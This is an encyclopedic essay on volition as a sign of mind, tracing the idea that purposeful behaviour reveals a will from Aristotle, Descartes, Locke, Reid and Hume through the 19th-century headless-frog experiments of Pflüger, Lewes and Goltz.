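# Volition as autonomous will: purposeful behaviour as a sign of mind

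## The claim that minds have will and matter does not

Volition, or will, is the capacity to start and guide one's own action. Philosophers have long used it to distinguish minds from matter, on the view that a mind can move itself but matter moves only when something else moves it. Nobody can observe another being's will directly, so this claim usually comes with the rule that purposeful behaviour is a sign of will. Behaviour is purposeful when it varies its means to reach or keep the same end, as when a person finds the front door locked and goes round to the back. The claim and the rule together make up the will criterion. Physiologists argued over it in the 1850s on the basis of experiments on headless frogs, engineers took it up in the 1940s in their work on self-correcting machines, and researchers now test versions of it on human brains, animals, unresponsive patients and AI systems.

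People ordinarily think that minds have will and matter does not. A Salem Press reference entry on the will illustrates this with a boulder that falls from a cliff and crushes a climber's leg. The boulder causes the injury, but nobody holds it responsible. People do hold human beings responsible, and a common explanation is that human beings have a will, meaning they can form mental events (volitions) that prompt the action they want. The entry defines will as a faculty of conscious beings, so awareness is part of the idea.

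Avi Sion, a present-day philosopher who self-publishes his books, accepts the claim without qualification. In *Volition and influence*, he describes the willing agent as an "unmoved mover", a soul that starts events without any prior cause forcing it to. He attributes will to every animal, though very little to a fly, and denies it to every robot, however autonomous its decisions look.

### The argument and its premises

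Written out as steps, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Only an aware being can will.
2. Mere matter is not aware.
3. So mere matter has no will.
4. Will shows itself in purposeful behaviour.
5. So purposeful behaviour reveals a will, and with it an aware being, a mind.

Awareness, or consciousness, means here that there is something it is like for the being to perceive, feel or act.

The conclusion does not follow from the argument as stated. Even if beings with a will behave purposefully, things without one might too, just as pavement can be wet without rain. The conclusion follows only if step 4 means "nothing without a will behaves purposefully", which is a much stronger claim and would be refuted by a single purposeful thing without a will.

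The argument also confuses a claim about what minds are with a rule about what counts as evidence of one. If a will is necessary for a mind, meaning that nothing without a will has a mind, then a being that perceived and felt but never willed anything would not count as a mind. Sion says we can observe that nothing has cognition without volition, but it is hard to see how anyone could have observed this, since a creature that perceived and never acted would show an observer no sign that it perceived. The claim that a will is sufficient for a mind, meaning that anything with a will has a mind, follows from the premise that only aware beings can will.

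A being can have a mind without showing purposeful behaviour. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid gave an example in a 1788 essay, available in a modernised edition as *The Will* (Reid, 2004). A man loses the power of speech to a stroke in his sleep, then wakes and tries to talk. He wills to speak but cannot. The companion essay, *Active Power in General* (Reid, 2004), gives the general rule that a person who stays silent may still have the power of speech. The absence of purposeful behaviour is therefore weak evidence that something lacks a mind, and the dispute is over whether its presence is sufficient evidence of one.

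The rule can be read more modestly, with purposeful behaviour as a sign that makes a mind more likely without guaranteeing one. Pernu (2017), in *The Five Marks of the Mental*, treats such features as signs or symptoms of mentality, not as a definition of it. He compares them to the marks of life. Growth, metabolism and reproduction are typical of living things, but no list of features belongs to all living things and to nothing else. Pernu's five marks are intentionality (the way thoughts are about things), consciousness, free will, teleology (directedness towards goals) and normativity (answering to standards of right and wrong). He treats consciousness, free will and teleology separately, while the will criterion combines something of each.

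### Self-initiation, purpose and awareness

An action is self-initiated when no outside stimulus determines whether or when it happens. It is purposeful when the agent adjusts its means to an end. It is an aware action when there is something it is like for the agent to perform it. People who speak of "will" often mean all of these at once. John Locke defined volition as an act by which the mind "knowingly" exerts control over some part of the person, and Reid shortened this to the mind's determination to do, or not to do, something we think is in our power. Reid added that whoever wills must have some conception of what they will, so he denied that a newborn wills to suck, although it sucks and swallows well.

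In ordinary adult life the features usually occur together, which is why one word seems enough for them. But it is easy to find other cases where some occur without the others.

| Case | Self-initiation | Purpose | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | No | No | None, on the usual assumption |
| Wound clock | In a thin sense | Its maker's only | None, on the usual assumption |
| Sleepwalker | Apparently | Apparently | Little or none |
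| Dog fetching a ball | Partly | Yes | Very probably |
| Person choosing a job | Largely | Yes | Yes |

Thomas Aquinas held in the *Summa Theologica* (CCEL online text) that the source of a stone's movement is outside it when somebody throws it upwards and inside it when it falls. On this account, movement from within could not by itself make an action voluntary. Aquinas also required movement for the sake of an end, and the Jacques Maritain Center's *Elements of Moral Theology*, which summarises his view, adds that the agent must know the end. If a thing reaches an end without knowing that end, something else must supply the knowledge. A wound clock, for example, runs by itself but serves the clockmaker's purpose, and it does not try another way to tell the time if somebody holds its hands still.

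A sleepwalker may get out of bed, step round a chair, open the door and remember nothing in the morning. No outside event seems to have started the walk, and the detour round the chair looks purposeful. It is hard to say whether the sleepwalker experienced any of it, because forgetting an experience is different from never having had it. In milder cases, Pernu points out, people dress, shop and even hold conversations without being fully aware of what they are doing. We still treat these actions as free, he adds, since we blame people for absent-mindedness. He notes a possible reply, that such actions depend on an earlier conscious decision, as when a pianist who now plays a piece without thinking once chose to practise it. Reid held that a drummer has no time to will each beat separately, so the single beats come from habit and are not willed at all. Sion (2004), in *Volition and Allied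 Causal Concepts*, suggests instead that so-called involuntary acts of will involve a minimum of attention, though watching the drummer would not settle whether Reid or Sion is right.

A dog that chases a thrown ball does not, strictly speaking, initiate the chase, because the throw sets it off. A dog that drops a ball at its owner's feet unprompted comes closer. The chase is clearly purposeful if the ball rolls under a fence and the dog runs round by the gate. Sion thinks that anyone who has owned a dog knows it has a will of its own. Reid also wrote about a dog, which is hungry and has meat in front of it but will be beaten if it touches the meat. Hunger pushes it toward the meat while fear pushes it away, and the dog follows the stronger impulse. A stone pulled by two ropes could be described in the same way, except that Reid's dog feels the pull. So a being might be aware and purposeful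 and still, on Reid's account, only go where the strongest impulse drives it.

The person choosing a job is the most likely to have all the features, and the choice resembles what Reid called calm deliberation, in which somebody weighs distant goods and evils without pressure from any passion. But an advertisement or a redundancy notice may have determined when the person chose. Self-initiation seems to be a matter of degree in everyone.

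### Free will and the word "matter"

Having a will is different from having free will. Reid, in *On the Liberty of Moral Agents*, defines liberty as "a power over the determinations of his own will", which is something beyond the will itself. He denies that an agent is free if its every voluntary decision follows necessarily from something involuntary, but he does not deny that it wills. Pernu similarly distinguishes the problem of how a will can affect the physical world at all from the problem of how it can be free.

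The Salem Press entry gives the example of a person walking to the corner to post a letter. Compatibilists consider the walk free because nobody forced it, even though the person's beliefs, desires and character caused it. Voluntarists consider it free only if the person could have chosen otherwise in exactly the same conditions. Both sides can agree that the person has a will, but Sion holds that there is no volition without freedom. If every human choice turned out to have a sufficient prior cause, he would have to conclude that people have no will, and the criterion would class them with stones. That seems a good reason to base the criterion on will alone and to debate freedom separately.

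It also helps us avoid mistaking unpredictability for a sign of will. The ticket that comes out of a fair raffle drum is unpredictable, but we don't credit the drum with a will. As Pernu remarks, arbitrary events are not willed. Sion, however, counts it as evidence of volition that animals move "unexpectedly and in inexplicable directions".

"Matter" causes as much confusion as "will". If the word covers everything physical, including brains, the premise that matter is not aware implies that no brain is aware, and a materialist will reject it from the outset. Thomas Hobbes, for instance, took mental events to be just events inside the body. If the word covers only unorganised things such as stones, most people will accept the premise, but it leaves open whether suitably organised matter can will. The premise is plausible in the narrow sense, but the argument needs the wider sense to reach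 its conclusion.

This dispute dates back at least to early imperial China. Pernu quotes a treatise from that period in which an unnamed questioner objects that body and soul must be two things, because the soul has consciousness and the body lacks it. The author, Fan Chên, answers that the soul is the functioning of the body, and that "body" and "soul" are separate names for a single object. The will criterion works only if the questioner is right or there is some other account of which matter counts as "mere".

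Saying what "physical" means is no easier. Pernu sets out a well-known dilemma. If the physical is whatever present physics recognises, then the view that everything is physical is almost certainly false, because present physics is incomplete. If it is whatever a finished physics would recognise, nobody knows what the word covers. Sion holds that the soul is not material and that it changes events inside the nervous system, in breach of laws that scientists consider unbreakable. This gives the claim a consequence in the physical world, but it conflicts with the principle that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Sion supports it with introspection, not measurements of nerve tissue.

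### Knowing willing only from one's own case

A person who raises an arm on purpose is directly aware of willing the movement and also sees it, but when someone else raises an arm, that person sees only the movement. This asymmetry is one source of the problem of other minds, the question of how anyone can know that other beings think and feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* reports A. J. Ayer's argument that even telepathy would not remove the asymmetry, because someone who came to share another person's feeling would just have one more feeling of their own.

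John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument that other people have feelings in 1865. They have bodies like his and show the outward signs that he knew feelings caused in his own case, so he inferred that they have feelings too. The will criterion is close to this argument, with willing in place of feeling, and faces the same objections. Nobody can check the conclusion. Norman Malcolm objected that people could not learn what "pain" or "thought" means from their own case alone, since they would have no standard for telling correct use of the word from incorrect. The inference also generalises from one example, which Pritchard calls defective because a correlation in a single, apparently unrepresentative case cannot support a conclusion about many.

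Alec Hyslop has tried to repair the argument in a way that creates a problem for the will criterion. Inferring a will from purposeful behaviour assumes that like effects have like causes, and Hyslop warns against this assumption because another body's behaviour might have a purely physical cause. He reasons instead from like causes to like effects. If certain physical states of my body cause my mental states, similar physical states in other people should cause similar mental states in them. This works well for other human beings, but the argument now depends on the similarity of bodies, so it gives less support the less a body resembles a human one.

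Many philosophers prefer to say that minds are the best explanation of what other people do, much as electrons are the best explanation of certain measurements. Robert Pargetter argues that this also applies to other species, even those that behave quite unlike us, and he dismisses rivals such as the hypothesis that God works other people like puppets. Such rivals are far-fetched for human beings, but for a simple organism or a machine the rival is an ordinary mechanism, which is not. On this approach, purposeful behaviour is evidence of a will only if no mechanism explains the behaviour equally well. Andrew Melnyk doubts that the approach can succeed on its own, because outward behaviour is not enough to support belief in another mind unless one adds what one knows from one's own case.

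Philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein reject the idea that the mind is hidden behind behaviour. For them, writhing and groaning are part of what we mean by "pain", not clues from which we infer it. Crispin Wright, for example, holds that such behaviour makes it reasonable to say that somebody is in pain unless we know of something that defeats the claim. This view is persuasive for people, since we learned the words from how people behave. It is less helpful for sleepwalkers and flies, because it is unclear whether the words apply to them.

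### The circle in the definition

Even if one of these answers shows that other people have minds, the definition of will still poses a difficulty. Locke included "knowingly" in his. Reid held that what people do by force of habit they do "without any thought at all—and consequently without will", in the modernised wording of Early Modern Texts' *The Liberty of Moral Agents*. Sion holds that if something affects an agent who was not at all aware of it, the result is not volition. On definitions like these, an observer has to establish that a being is aware before calling its behaviour willed, but will was supposed to be the sign that a being is aware.

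A longer or more detailed record of behaviour does not make the argument less circular. Pernu discusses the philosophers' zombie, an imagined creature exactly like one of us except that it has no conscious awareness. If such a creature is possible, then every movement a person with will makes could also occur without awareness, and so, if will includes awareness, without will.

One response is to drop awareness from the definition. Behaviour could then establish a will, because an observer can hope to detect self-initiation and the adjustment of means to ends. But a will would no longer guarantee a mind, and the sleepwalker might have a will without any awareness. Another response is to keep awareness in the definition and look for separate evidence of it, as Sion does in practice. He credits animals with cognition partly because they have sense organs and nervous systems, and he rules out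 robots because people programmed them, directly or through other machines. He would therefore distinguish a cat from a robot by anatomy and origin even if they behaved identically.

Pernu distinguishes access consciousness, in which information is available to a being for controlling what it does, from phenomenal consciousness, which is what the experience is like. He thinks free will involves access consciousness, and behaviour can be evidence of that, because a being that lacks the information will act differently. A good enough test might therefore show that an agent has access to its own goals and actions. It would still not show that the agent has phenomenal consciousness, which is what the will criterion was meant to detect.

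## Active minds and passive matter, from Aristotle to Reid

### Aristotle's self-movers

The contrast between things that move themselves and things that must be moved by something else is older than any theory of the will. Aristotle set it out carefully in his *Physics* in the fourth century BC. In his example, a stick moves a stone, a hand moves the stick and a man moves the hand. The series stops there because the man moves himself. Aristotle called self-motion a characteristic of life that only living things have.

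Aristotle had to explain why fire rises and stones fall when nobody pushes them. He argued that a thing able to make itself walk can also make itself stop. If fire carried itself upwards, it should also be able to carry itself down, but it never does. He concluded that fire contains a source of being moved but not a source of moving. Reid relied on a version of this test more than two thousand years later.

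Aristotle thought that animals move themselves, but not as undivided wholes. An undivided thing could no more give itself the motion it receives than a person could teach and learn the same geometry lesson at once, so one part of the animal must move another. In *On the Soul*, available in English on the website Classics in the History of Psychology, he looks for the moving part by elimination. It cannot be the power of nutrition, because plants have that and stay where they are. Nor can it be sensation, because some animals have sensation but never move from their spot. Knowledge is not enough either, since a doctor who knows medicine is not always healing somebody. Appetite looks more promising, but it doesn't always determine what people do, since some resist temptation.

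Aristotle concludes that appetite moves animals, and that thought or imagination presents appetite with its object. But the object sets the appetite going, so the first mover is the good that the animal could obtain by acting. This good moves the animal without itself being moved. A dog running to its dinner is therefore less of a self-mover than it looks, because the dinner seems to start the run.

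The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025) holds that the first mover is, strictly speaking, the dog's awareness of the dinner, not the dinner. Perceiving something good for it warms the dog's body slightly, and the warmth starts a chain of bodily changes that ends in the legs. Aristotle's phrase, that the object moves the animal "by being apprehended in thought or imagination", seems to fit either reading. The encyclopedia's reading suits the will criterion better because it places the origin of the movement inside the animal and makes awareness part of the cause. It covers insects as well as people, because Aristotle wanted one account for every animal that moves around.

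Aristotle also conceded that animals do not strictly originate even their own walking, which is harder to reconcile with the criterion. He believed that there had always been motion, and he considered an objection: if an animal can get up and walk after complete rest, perhaps the whole universe once started from rest too. He replied that the animal was never completely at rest, because it was breathing and digesting food that came from outside. The animal sleeps while it digests the food, then wakes and moves when the nourishment spreads through its body. By this reasoning, no animal's action is self-initiated if a self-initiated action must owe nothing to outside causes.

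### Descartes's machines

Aristotle thought that stones had their own tendency to move downwards, but René Descartes denied matter even that. In *Principles of Philosophy* he held that the nature of body consists only in extension, which means taking up space, and not in weight, hardness or colour. As the historian of philosophy Hatfield explains, this left matter with only size, shape, position and motion. Nothing in extension could start a movement, so Descartes held that God put motion into matter at the creation and keeps the total amount the same.

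Descartes thought such inert matter could do a great deal. In the fifth part of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he imagines that God builds a human body without a soul. Heat in the heart, like the heat in a stack of damp hay, drives the blood round the body. The finest parts of the blood, which he calls animal spirits, rise to the brain and flow through the nerves into the muscles. The heartbeat follows from the arrangement of the parts as necessarily as a clock's movement follows from its weights and wheels. The senses and memory, both bodily on his account, could steer the spirits so that the limbs moved in ways suited to outside objects and to hunger or thirst, without guidance from the will. He pointed out that severed heads go on moving and biting the earth for a short while, and that craftsmen made automata with very few parts perform a surprising variety of movements.

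This is a serious problem for the will criterion, and Descartes, who raised it, firmly believed in the division between willing minds and inert matter. If a machine without a will can go after food when it is hungry and adjust its movements to what is in front of it, then everyday purposeful behaviour is not a sign of a will. Descartes needed a better sign. He thought that nobody could tell a machine with the organs and outward form of an ape from a real ape, but that there were two ways to tell a machine in human form from a real human.

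Descartes's first test for telling people from machines is speech. He could easily conceive of a machine that asked what you wanted when you touched it in one place and cried out in pain when you touched it in another. But it could not arrange words variously enough to reply sensibly to whatever somebody said to it, which even the dullest person can do. His second test is the range of things it can do. A machine might do some things better than any of us, but it would fail at others, because each of its actions needs a particular arrangement of parts, while reason is a "universal instrument" that serves on every occasion. He considered it morally impossible, meaning impossible for practical purposes, that a machine could have enough arrangements to cope with every situation in life.

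In Descartes's view, animals fail both tests. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words but don't show that they understand them, whereas people born deaf and mute, who lack the usual organs of speech, invent their own signs. Many animals outdo us at particular tasks but show no skill at all in others. He took this uneven skill as evidence against their having minds, since a clock has no mind and also keeps better time than we do.

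It is tempting to read this as "animals cannot talk, so they feel nothing", which would be a terrible argument. Lex Newman (2001), in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, reconstructs a better one:

1. Mechanical causes are enough to explain everything animals do, apart from what looks like reasoning.
2. Mechanical causes are also the best explanation of what looks like reasoning in animals.
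3. We should not believe in things that explain nothing.
4. So we should not believe in animal souls, or in animal consciousness.

The French essayist Montaigne had argued, to the contrary, that similar results must come from similar faculties. Newman finds a reply in Descartes, who held that the same movement can come from a mechanism or from a will, just as the last domino falls the same way whether a lever or a hand tipped the first. That answers Montaigne, but Descartes must then explain how he knows which of the two causes moves a dog. Pierre Gassendi complained at the time that Descartes attributed animal behaviour to blind impulse but explained similar human behaviour quite differently. The third step is probably the weakest. It might show that we do not need animal awareness to explain what animals do, but that would not show that animals have none. And when a person runs from a wolf,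 seeing the wolf certainly seems to be part of the reason.

Newman also disagrees with most commentators about what the two tests are for. They take the tests to reveal whether a being has reason, while he thinks that failing shows that reason is not at work but passing doesn't show that it is. This difference now matters in practice because chatbots give apt replies to most of what people say to them. On the usual reading, either chatbots have reason or Descartes was wrong about what machines can do, whereas on Newman's reading they have merely not failed. His reading fits the wording of the tests, which Descartes introduces as ways of knowing that machines are not really men, but it fits less well with Descartes's confidence that no machine would ever pass them.

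A mechanist could still believe that animals have a will. Thomas Hobbes defined will in *Leviathan* as the last appetite or aversion before the action, and concluded that any beast that deliberates has one. Hobbes and Descartes could have watched the same dog hesitate at a gate and disagreed about whether it willed anything, because they meant different things by the word. T. H. Huxley revived the Cartesian view of animals, in an altered form, in the 1870s.

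### Locke, Berkeley and Reid on active power

In Book II, Chapter XXI of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke traced our idea of beginning a motion to the experience of willing. He distinguished active power, the power to make a change, from passive power, the power to undergo one. He held that we know of only two sorts of action, thinking and motion, and that bodies give us no idea of thinking or of beginning a motion. A billiard ball at rest shows no power to move, and when the cue strikes it, its motion is something that happens to it. When it hits a second ball, it only passes on motion it had received, and loses as much as the other ball gains. But we find that we can move parts of our bodies that were at rest merely by willing it. Locke concluded that our clearest idea of active power comes from our own minds.

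This argument proves less than later writers wanted. Locke says he is explaining how we come by the idea of power, not where power itself originates. Someone who had only ever seen light from candles would get the idea of light from candles, even though the sun also gives light. Locke also thought, notoriously, that God could give suitably arranged matter the power to think, which suggests he did not believe he had shown that matter must be passive.

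George Berkeley, an Irish philosopher and later a bishop, argued for the stronger conclusion that only minds can cause anything in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710). He claims that what we perceive, such as colours, shapes and movements, consists of ideas, which exist only in minds. An idea contains only what we perceive in it, and we perceive no power or activity there, so ideas are inert and cannot cause one another. Yet our ideas keep changing, and something must cause the changes. It cannot be matter, since Berkeley has already argued that no matter exists outside all minds. The cause must therefore be an active substance without a body, a spirit. We can call up the image of a horse and dismiss it by willing, which shows a spirit at work on a small scale. We cannot choose what we see when we open our eyes in daylight, so some other, more powerful will must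 produce it, and Berkeley identifies that will as God's.

Berkeley's argument depends heavily on its first step, that physical objects are ideas. If a billiard ball is an idea, it has no powers beyond those we perceive in it. But if it exists outside the mind, it may have a power we have failed to notice, just as nobody can see that a wire is live. Berkeley's conclusion that only spirits act is therefore available only to people who accept his idealism, and most defenders of the will criterion do not. They want matter to exist so that they can contrast it, as passive, with active minds.

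Reid rejected Berkeley's idealism and kept the conclusion. His argument, in *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), goes roughly like this:

1. A power to produce an effect is also a power not to produce it.
2. Something must therefore determine whether the power is used.
3. We can conceive of nothing that could do so except a will.
4. Nobody can will without some conception of what they will.
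5. So only a being with understanding and will has active power, and only such a being is a cause in the strict sense.

Reid accepted saying that the sun melts wax as a loose way of speaking, in which "cause" means an event regularly followed by another according to a law of nature. But a law does not do anything. Newton's law of gravitation describes how the planets move, but Reid thought it did not explain what moves them. He held that the real cause must be an agent acting according to the law, either God or something God has put in charge.

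The argument depends mostly on its first step, which applies Aristotle's test for fire to causes in general. Ordinary usage doesn't support this step, since we say that acid has the power to dissolve chalk even though it cannot fail to dissolve chalk dropped into it. Reid can reply that this is power only in the loose sense, but then he has defined the strict sense so that only agents with a will could satisfy it, and his conclusion adds little to that definition. The third step is faulty because it infers what there is from what we can conceive. Reid was candid about this, saying that if somebody claimed that a being could be an efficient cause of something it could neither conceive nor will, he would not understand the language they were speaking.

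By Reid's standard, the hungry dog in his example, which can only follow its stronger impulse, apparently lacks active power in the strict sense, just as a stone does. Purposeful behaviour would then be a poor guide to the kind of agency Reid cared about.

### Hume's reply

Locke, Berkeley and Reid all relied on the idea that each of us knows real agency from our own case. David Hume had attacked this idea in 1748, forty years before Reid's book, in the seventh section of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*. He agreed with Locke about billiard balls. We see one ball strike another and the second ball move, but we never see any power that makes the second event follow the first. Hume added that the same is true of willing. I will my arm to rise and it rises, and I learn from experience that the one regularly follows the other, but I have no more insight into how my willing produces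 the movement than into how one ball moves another.

He supported this with several observations. If we perceived the power of the will, we would understand how mind and body are joined, but nothing is more mysterious. We would also know in advance why the will can move the tongue and fingers but not the heart or liver, but we learn the limits of our control only by trying. A man whose arm has just become paralysed often tries to move it in the usual way, and he is as conscious of a power to move it as a healthy man is. Since he has no such power, what either man is conscious of cannot be the power itself. Finally, the will moves the arm indirectly, by first moving nerves, muscles and animal spirits, or something still smaller. Most people who raise an arm have never heard of these, and we can hardly perceive our power over something if we do not know what it is.

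Hume thought Berkeley's example of calling up an image at will was no more successful, although the anatomical point seems not to apply to it because no muscles are involved. He argued that we do not perceive how the mind produces an idea, and that we learn from experience how far we can control our thoughts. We control them better in the morning than in the evening, for instance, and better before a heavy meal than after one. He also argued that if we deny power to bodies because we cannot understand how they act on each other, we should deny it to God for the same reason.

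Descartes had already faced a related difficulty. He held that the soul moves the body at the pineal gland, a small organ in the brain. *Philosophical Perspectives on Behavior*, a chapter on theories of what moves people and things, reports that many of his contemporaries could not understand how something without shape, position or mass could move even a small piece of flesh. Hume's point is more general, because it would still hold if somebody found the right organ. A complete list of the events between the decision and the movement would only give us more pairs of events, one following the other.

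In reply, Reid conceded that we are not conscious of power. He thought that we are conscious of effort and infer the power. He even allowed that nobody knows whether an act of will has any physical effect on the nerves or is only the occasion on which some other cause moves them. Still, he maintained that a person who knows that an event depends on their will, and deliberately wills it, is responsible for it. This is a reasonable view of responsibility, but it leaves his strict sense of "cause" without an example that anyone has observed.

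Even if Hume's argument is sound, willing may sometimes move things, and a person still differs from a billiard ball. The person has a conscious volition that regularly comes before the movement and concerns that movement, while the ball presumably has none. A defender of the will criterion could still say that minds differ from matter in having volitions, but would have to give up the claim that we directly experience minds as active and matter as passive. Much of the criterion's appeal came from that claim.

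### Matter that acts

Other philosophers attacked the contrast by denying that matter is passive. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued in the 1690s that Descartes's account of body was bad physics. If a body were only extension, a large ball at rest would have nothing to resist a small moving one with, and the small ball would carry it along without slowing down. Since this does not happen, Leibniz concluded that bodies must have force as well as shape and size. He traced this force to simple substances without parts, which he later called monads. Each monad has perceptions, mostly without awareness, and appetition, an inner striving that carries it from one perception to the next. A human mind is a monad with reason and clear perceptions, while a stone is a heap of monads whose perceptions are far duller.

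Leibniz thought that mechanism could not explain the mind. In the *Monadology* (1714) he imagines a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. But he also held that bodies move exactly as they would if there were no souls, because God has arranged for bodies and souls to correspond. An observer could therefore give a full mechanical account of everything a dog does, and the dog would still have a soul. On this view, nobody could establish that a mind was present by showing that mechanism had failed to explain some behaviour.

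Joseph Priestley, the chemist and dissenting minister, drew a materialist conclusion from the activity of matter. In *Disquisitions Relating to Matter and Spirit* (1777) he argued that a body keeps its shape only because its particles attract one another. Without that attraction, the body would fall apart until no matter was left. He attributed the solidity we feel to repulsion, which acts before surfaces touch. Matter therefore could not exist without its powers, so they could not be something added to an inert substance. Priestley believed this removed the old reason for denying that matter can think, which was that thought is active and matter is not. He added that we find thought only together with an organised brain, and that it commonly weakens as the body does.

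Attraction is not an act of will, and Priestley's physics leaves open whether organised matter can will. But the Cartesian argument was meant to settle that question by appealing to the nature of matter, and that appeal fails if matter has powers of its own.

Arthur Schopenhauer went furthest in attributing will to matter. In *The World as Will and Representation*, published at the end of 1818, he observed that each of us knows our own body both from the outside, as an object among others, and from within, as will. He inferred that everything else also has an inner nature, and that this too is will. *Philosophical Perspectives on Behavior* quotes him on the "strong and unceasing impulse" with which water hurries to the ocean and on the eagerness of electric poles to reunite. Spinoza had remarked that a stone flying through the air, if it were conscious, would believe it flew of its own free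 will, and Schopenhauer replied that the stone would be right.

The chapter presents these passages as amusing, on the grounds that gravity and magnetism are mindless forces and physicists understood them well enough in Schopenhauer's day. That is a little unfair. He accepted what physicists said about how water moves, and he did not think it was aware of anything. He claimed that physics doesn't explain what a force is, and that we know the answer in our own case. He still distinguished stones from animals, but he did so by cognition. A stone moves when something pushes it, a plant responds to a stimulus, and an animal acts on a motive, which it must perceive or imagine. If everything has a will, then only awareness can separate minds from matter.

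Few people have followed Schopenhauer. The obvious weakness of his argument is that it generalises from one body to the whole of nature, a much longer leap than inferring my neighbour's mind from my own. It is also hard to say what a will without awareness or any particular aim is, or how it differs from a force. He answered that he was explaining force by will, the less familiar by the more familiar. But if Hume was right that we have no insight into how our own will moves an arm, the will is not familiar in the way his explanation requires.

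## The headless frog and the search for a sign of mind, 1853–1890

While philosophers argued about whether matter could act, physiologists were experimenting on headless frogs. Descartes had noticed that severed heads go on biting the earth for a while, for no obvious purpose, but a headless frog's body moves in ways that seem purposeful.

Many of these movements had a mechanical explanation by 1850. The English physiologist Marshall Hall held that an irritation of the skin sends a signal along a nerve to the spinal cord, which then sends a signal to the muscles without help from the soul or the will. People blink in this way when a friend pretends to hit them, even if they know the blow won't land. Hall knew that a frog without a brain will wipe acid from its skin. According to *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016), Hall took this as evidence that such reflexes are purely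 mechanical.

### Pflüger's experiment

The German physiologist Eduard Pflüger attacked Hall's view in a book published in 1853. Laboratory manuals later described his best-known experiment roughly like this:

1. Destroy a frog's brain, leave its spinal cord in place and hang the frog from a hook.
2. Touch its thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid, and note which foot it uses to wipe the acid away.
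3. Rinse off the acid and wait five minutes.
4. Cut off the foot that did the wiping, and apply the acid again.

The manuals told students to destroy the brain with a needle, a procedure called pithing, while Pflüger apparently cut off the whole head. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist and philosopher William James described what happens next in a frog with only its spinal cord left. The stump makes useless movements. Then many frogs pause, "as if for deliberation", and quickly bring the other foot across to the sore spot. Some frogs rub the thigh against a nearby surface instead, and in others the stump keeps waving.

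The frogs that switch feet keep the same end but change the means, which is what purposeful behaviour was supposed to be. Pflüger concluded that the spinal cord produces its own consciousness, separate from the brain's. He was vague about what he meant by consciousness, but his conclusion implied that a knife could divide it, since a piece of spinal cord could be conscious after being cut off from the brain. It is hard to see how a soul without parts could be responsible for a consciousness that can be divided.

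James reports an argument that Pflüger and his English ally George Henry Lewes based on the frog's switch from one foot to the other. If irritating the skin set off the right leg as a trigger fires one barrel of a shotgun, cutting off the right foot would spoil the wiping but would not make the left leg move. Pulling the right trigger does not fire the left barrel when the right one is empty. But if the leg moved in order to remove the acid, we would expect the frog to try something else when the first attempt failed.

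This argument applies only to a very simple machine. When the stump misses, the acid stays on the skin, so the nerves keep sending signals to the cord. A mechanism could answer a short irritation with the near foot and a longer one with the far foot. It would then switch feet whenever the first wipe failed, without any idea of the goal. The pause before the switch fits this explanation at least as well as it fits deliberation.

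### Lewes's dilemma

Lewes, a literary critic and philosopher who also worked in physiology, repeated Pflüger's experiments and devised others. The case he presented to the British Association in 1858 was a dilemma. If some kind of behaviour is a sign of sensation and will, he thought he could find it in a headless frog, which must then feel and will too. If no behaviour is such a sign, we have no reason to attribute feeling or will to a healthy frog either. The same would presumably apply to other people, since we know their minds only from outside.

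Lewes illustrated this with a frog whose spinal cord he had cut partway down the back. When he irritated the front of the frog, it crawled away on its front legs, dragging its hind legs. Most people would say the hind legs were paralysed. But when he irritated the hind part with acid, the hind legs tried to crawl and the front legs lay still. Lewes argued that if lying still proved the hind legs had lost their will, it proved the same about the front legs, although those were still connected to the brain. He concluded that each segment of the animal has its own centre of volition.

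One apparent difference between the two halves is that the one with the brain can start moving without being touched. This would have mattered to Lewes in 1858, when he treated spontaneity (self-initiated action) and choice as the two signs of will. By 1877 he had dropped spontaneity. He argued that an outside stimulus sets off both the tail-wagging people call spontaneous, when a dog sees its master, and the wagging they call a reflex, when somebody tickles the belly of a dog with a severed spinal cord. Klein points out that Lewes also had a motive for dropping spontaneity, because experiments had shown that frogs lose it when the upper part of the brain is removed.

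Klein's comparison with a library catalogue suggests a way out of the dilemma. A card in the catalogue is a good sign that the book is on the shelf, even though the book is sometimes missing. Purposeful behaviour might similarly be a good sign of a mind in general but misleading in a headless frog. But anyone who says this needs a reason, apart from the behaviour, to treat the frog as an exception. The obvious reason is that it has no brain, but relying on that means giving anatomy more weight than behaviour as evidence of a mind.

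Another way to resist Pflüger is to separate feeling from willing, which Lewes tended to treat together. A person feels the tickle that sets off a sneeze but doesn't will the sneeze. Similarly, a headless frog's spinal cord might feel the acid without willing the wiping, a possibility that Lewes's dilemma leaves out. But an observer would then need a sign of will that is not merely a sign of feeling, and Lewes could answer that the switch of feet is one.

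### Training and later experiments

The German philosopher and psychologist Rudolf Hermann Lotze soon offered a mechanical explanation of the switch. He suggested that the frog's nervous system had learned the movements while the animal still had a brain. They look purposeful because they are complicated, but after the operation they happen without awareness, much as an experienced knitter can keep knitting during a conversation.

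An experiment that T. H. Huxley reported in 1870 is evidence against this. The experimenter lays a brainless frog on its back, holds one leg straight up and puts acid on it. The frog raises the other leg to the same odd position and wipes the acid off. Few frogs can have practised that movement before. Klein considers Lotze's reply discredited, and it is if Lotze meant that the cord stores a ready-made movement for each situation. But a mechanism can also be general. If the cord guides a foot towards the irritated spot from wherever the legs are, it will work in positions the frog has never been in. Descartes overlooked this possibility too when he assumed that a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for every action.

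The German physiologist Friedrich Goltz published more striking results in 1869. He put a frog under water beneath an inverted glass jar. The frog swam up, met the glass, swam down and came out under the rim. In another experiment he placed a barrier between a frog and a window and irritated the frog's hind legs. The frog hopped towards the light and went round the barrier, and when he moved the barrier to block the new path, it found another way round. Klein describes the frog under the jar as having no brain, but on James's account Goltz had removed only the cerebral hemispheres, the uppermost part of the brain. Goltz inferred that intelligence in frogs belongs to lower parts, the optic lobes and the cerebellum. The jar experiment is therefore evidence of what a frog can do without its hemispheres, not of intelligence in the spinal cord.

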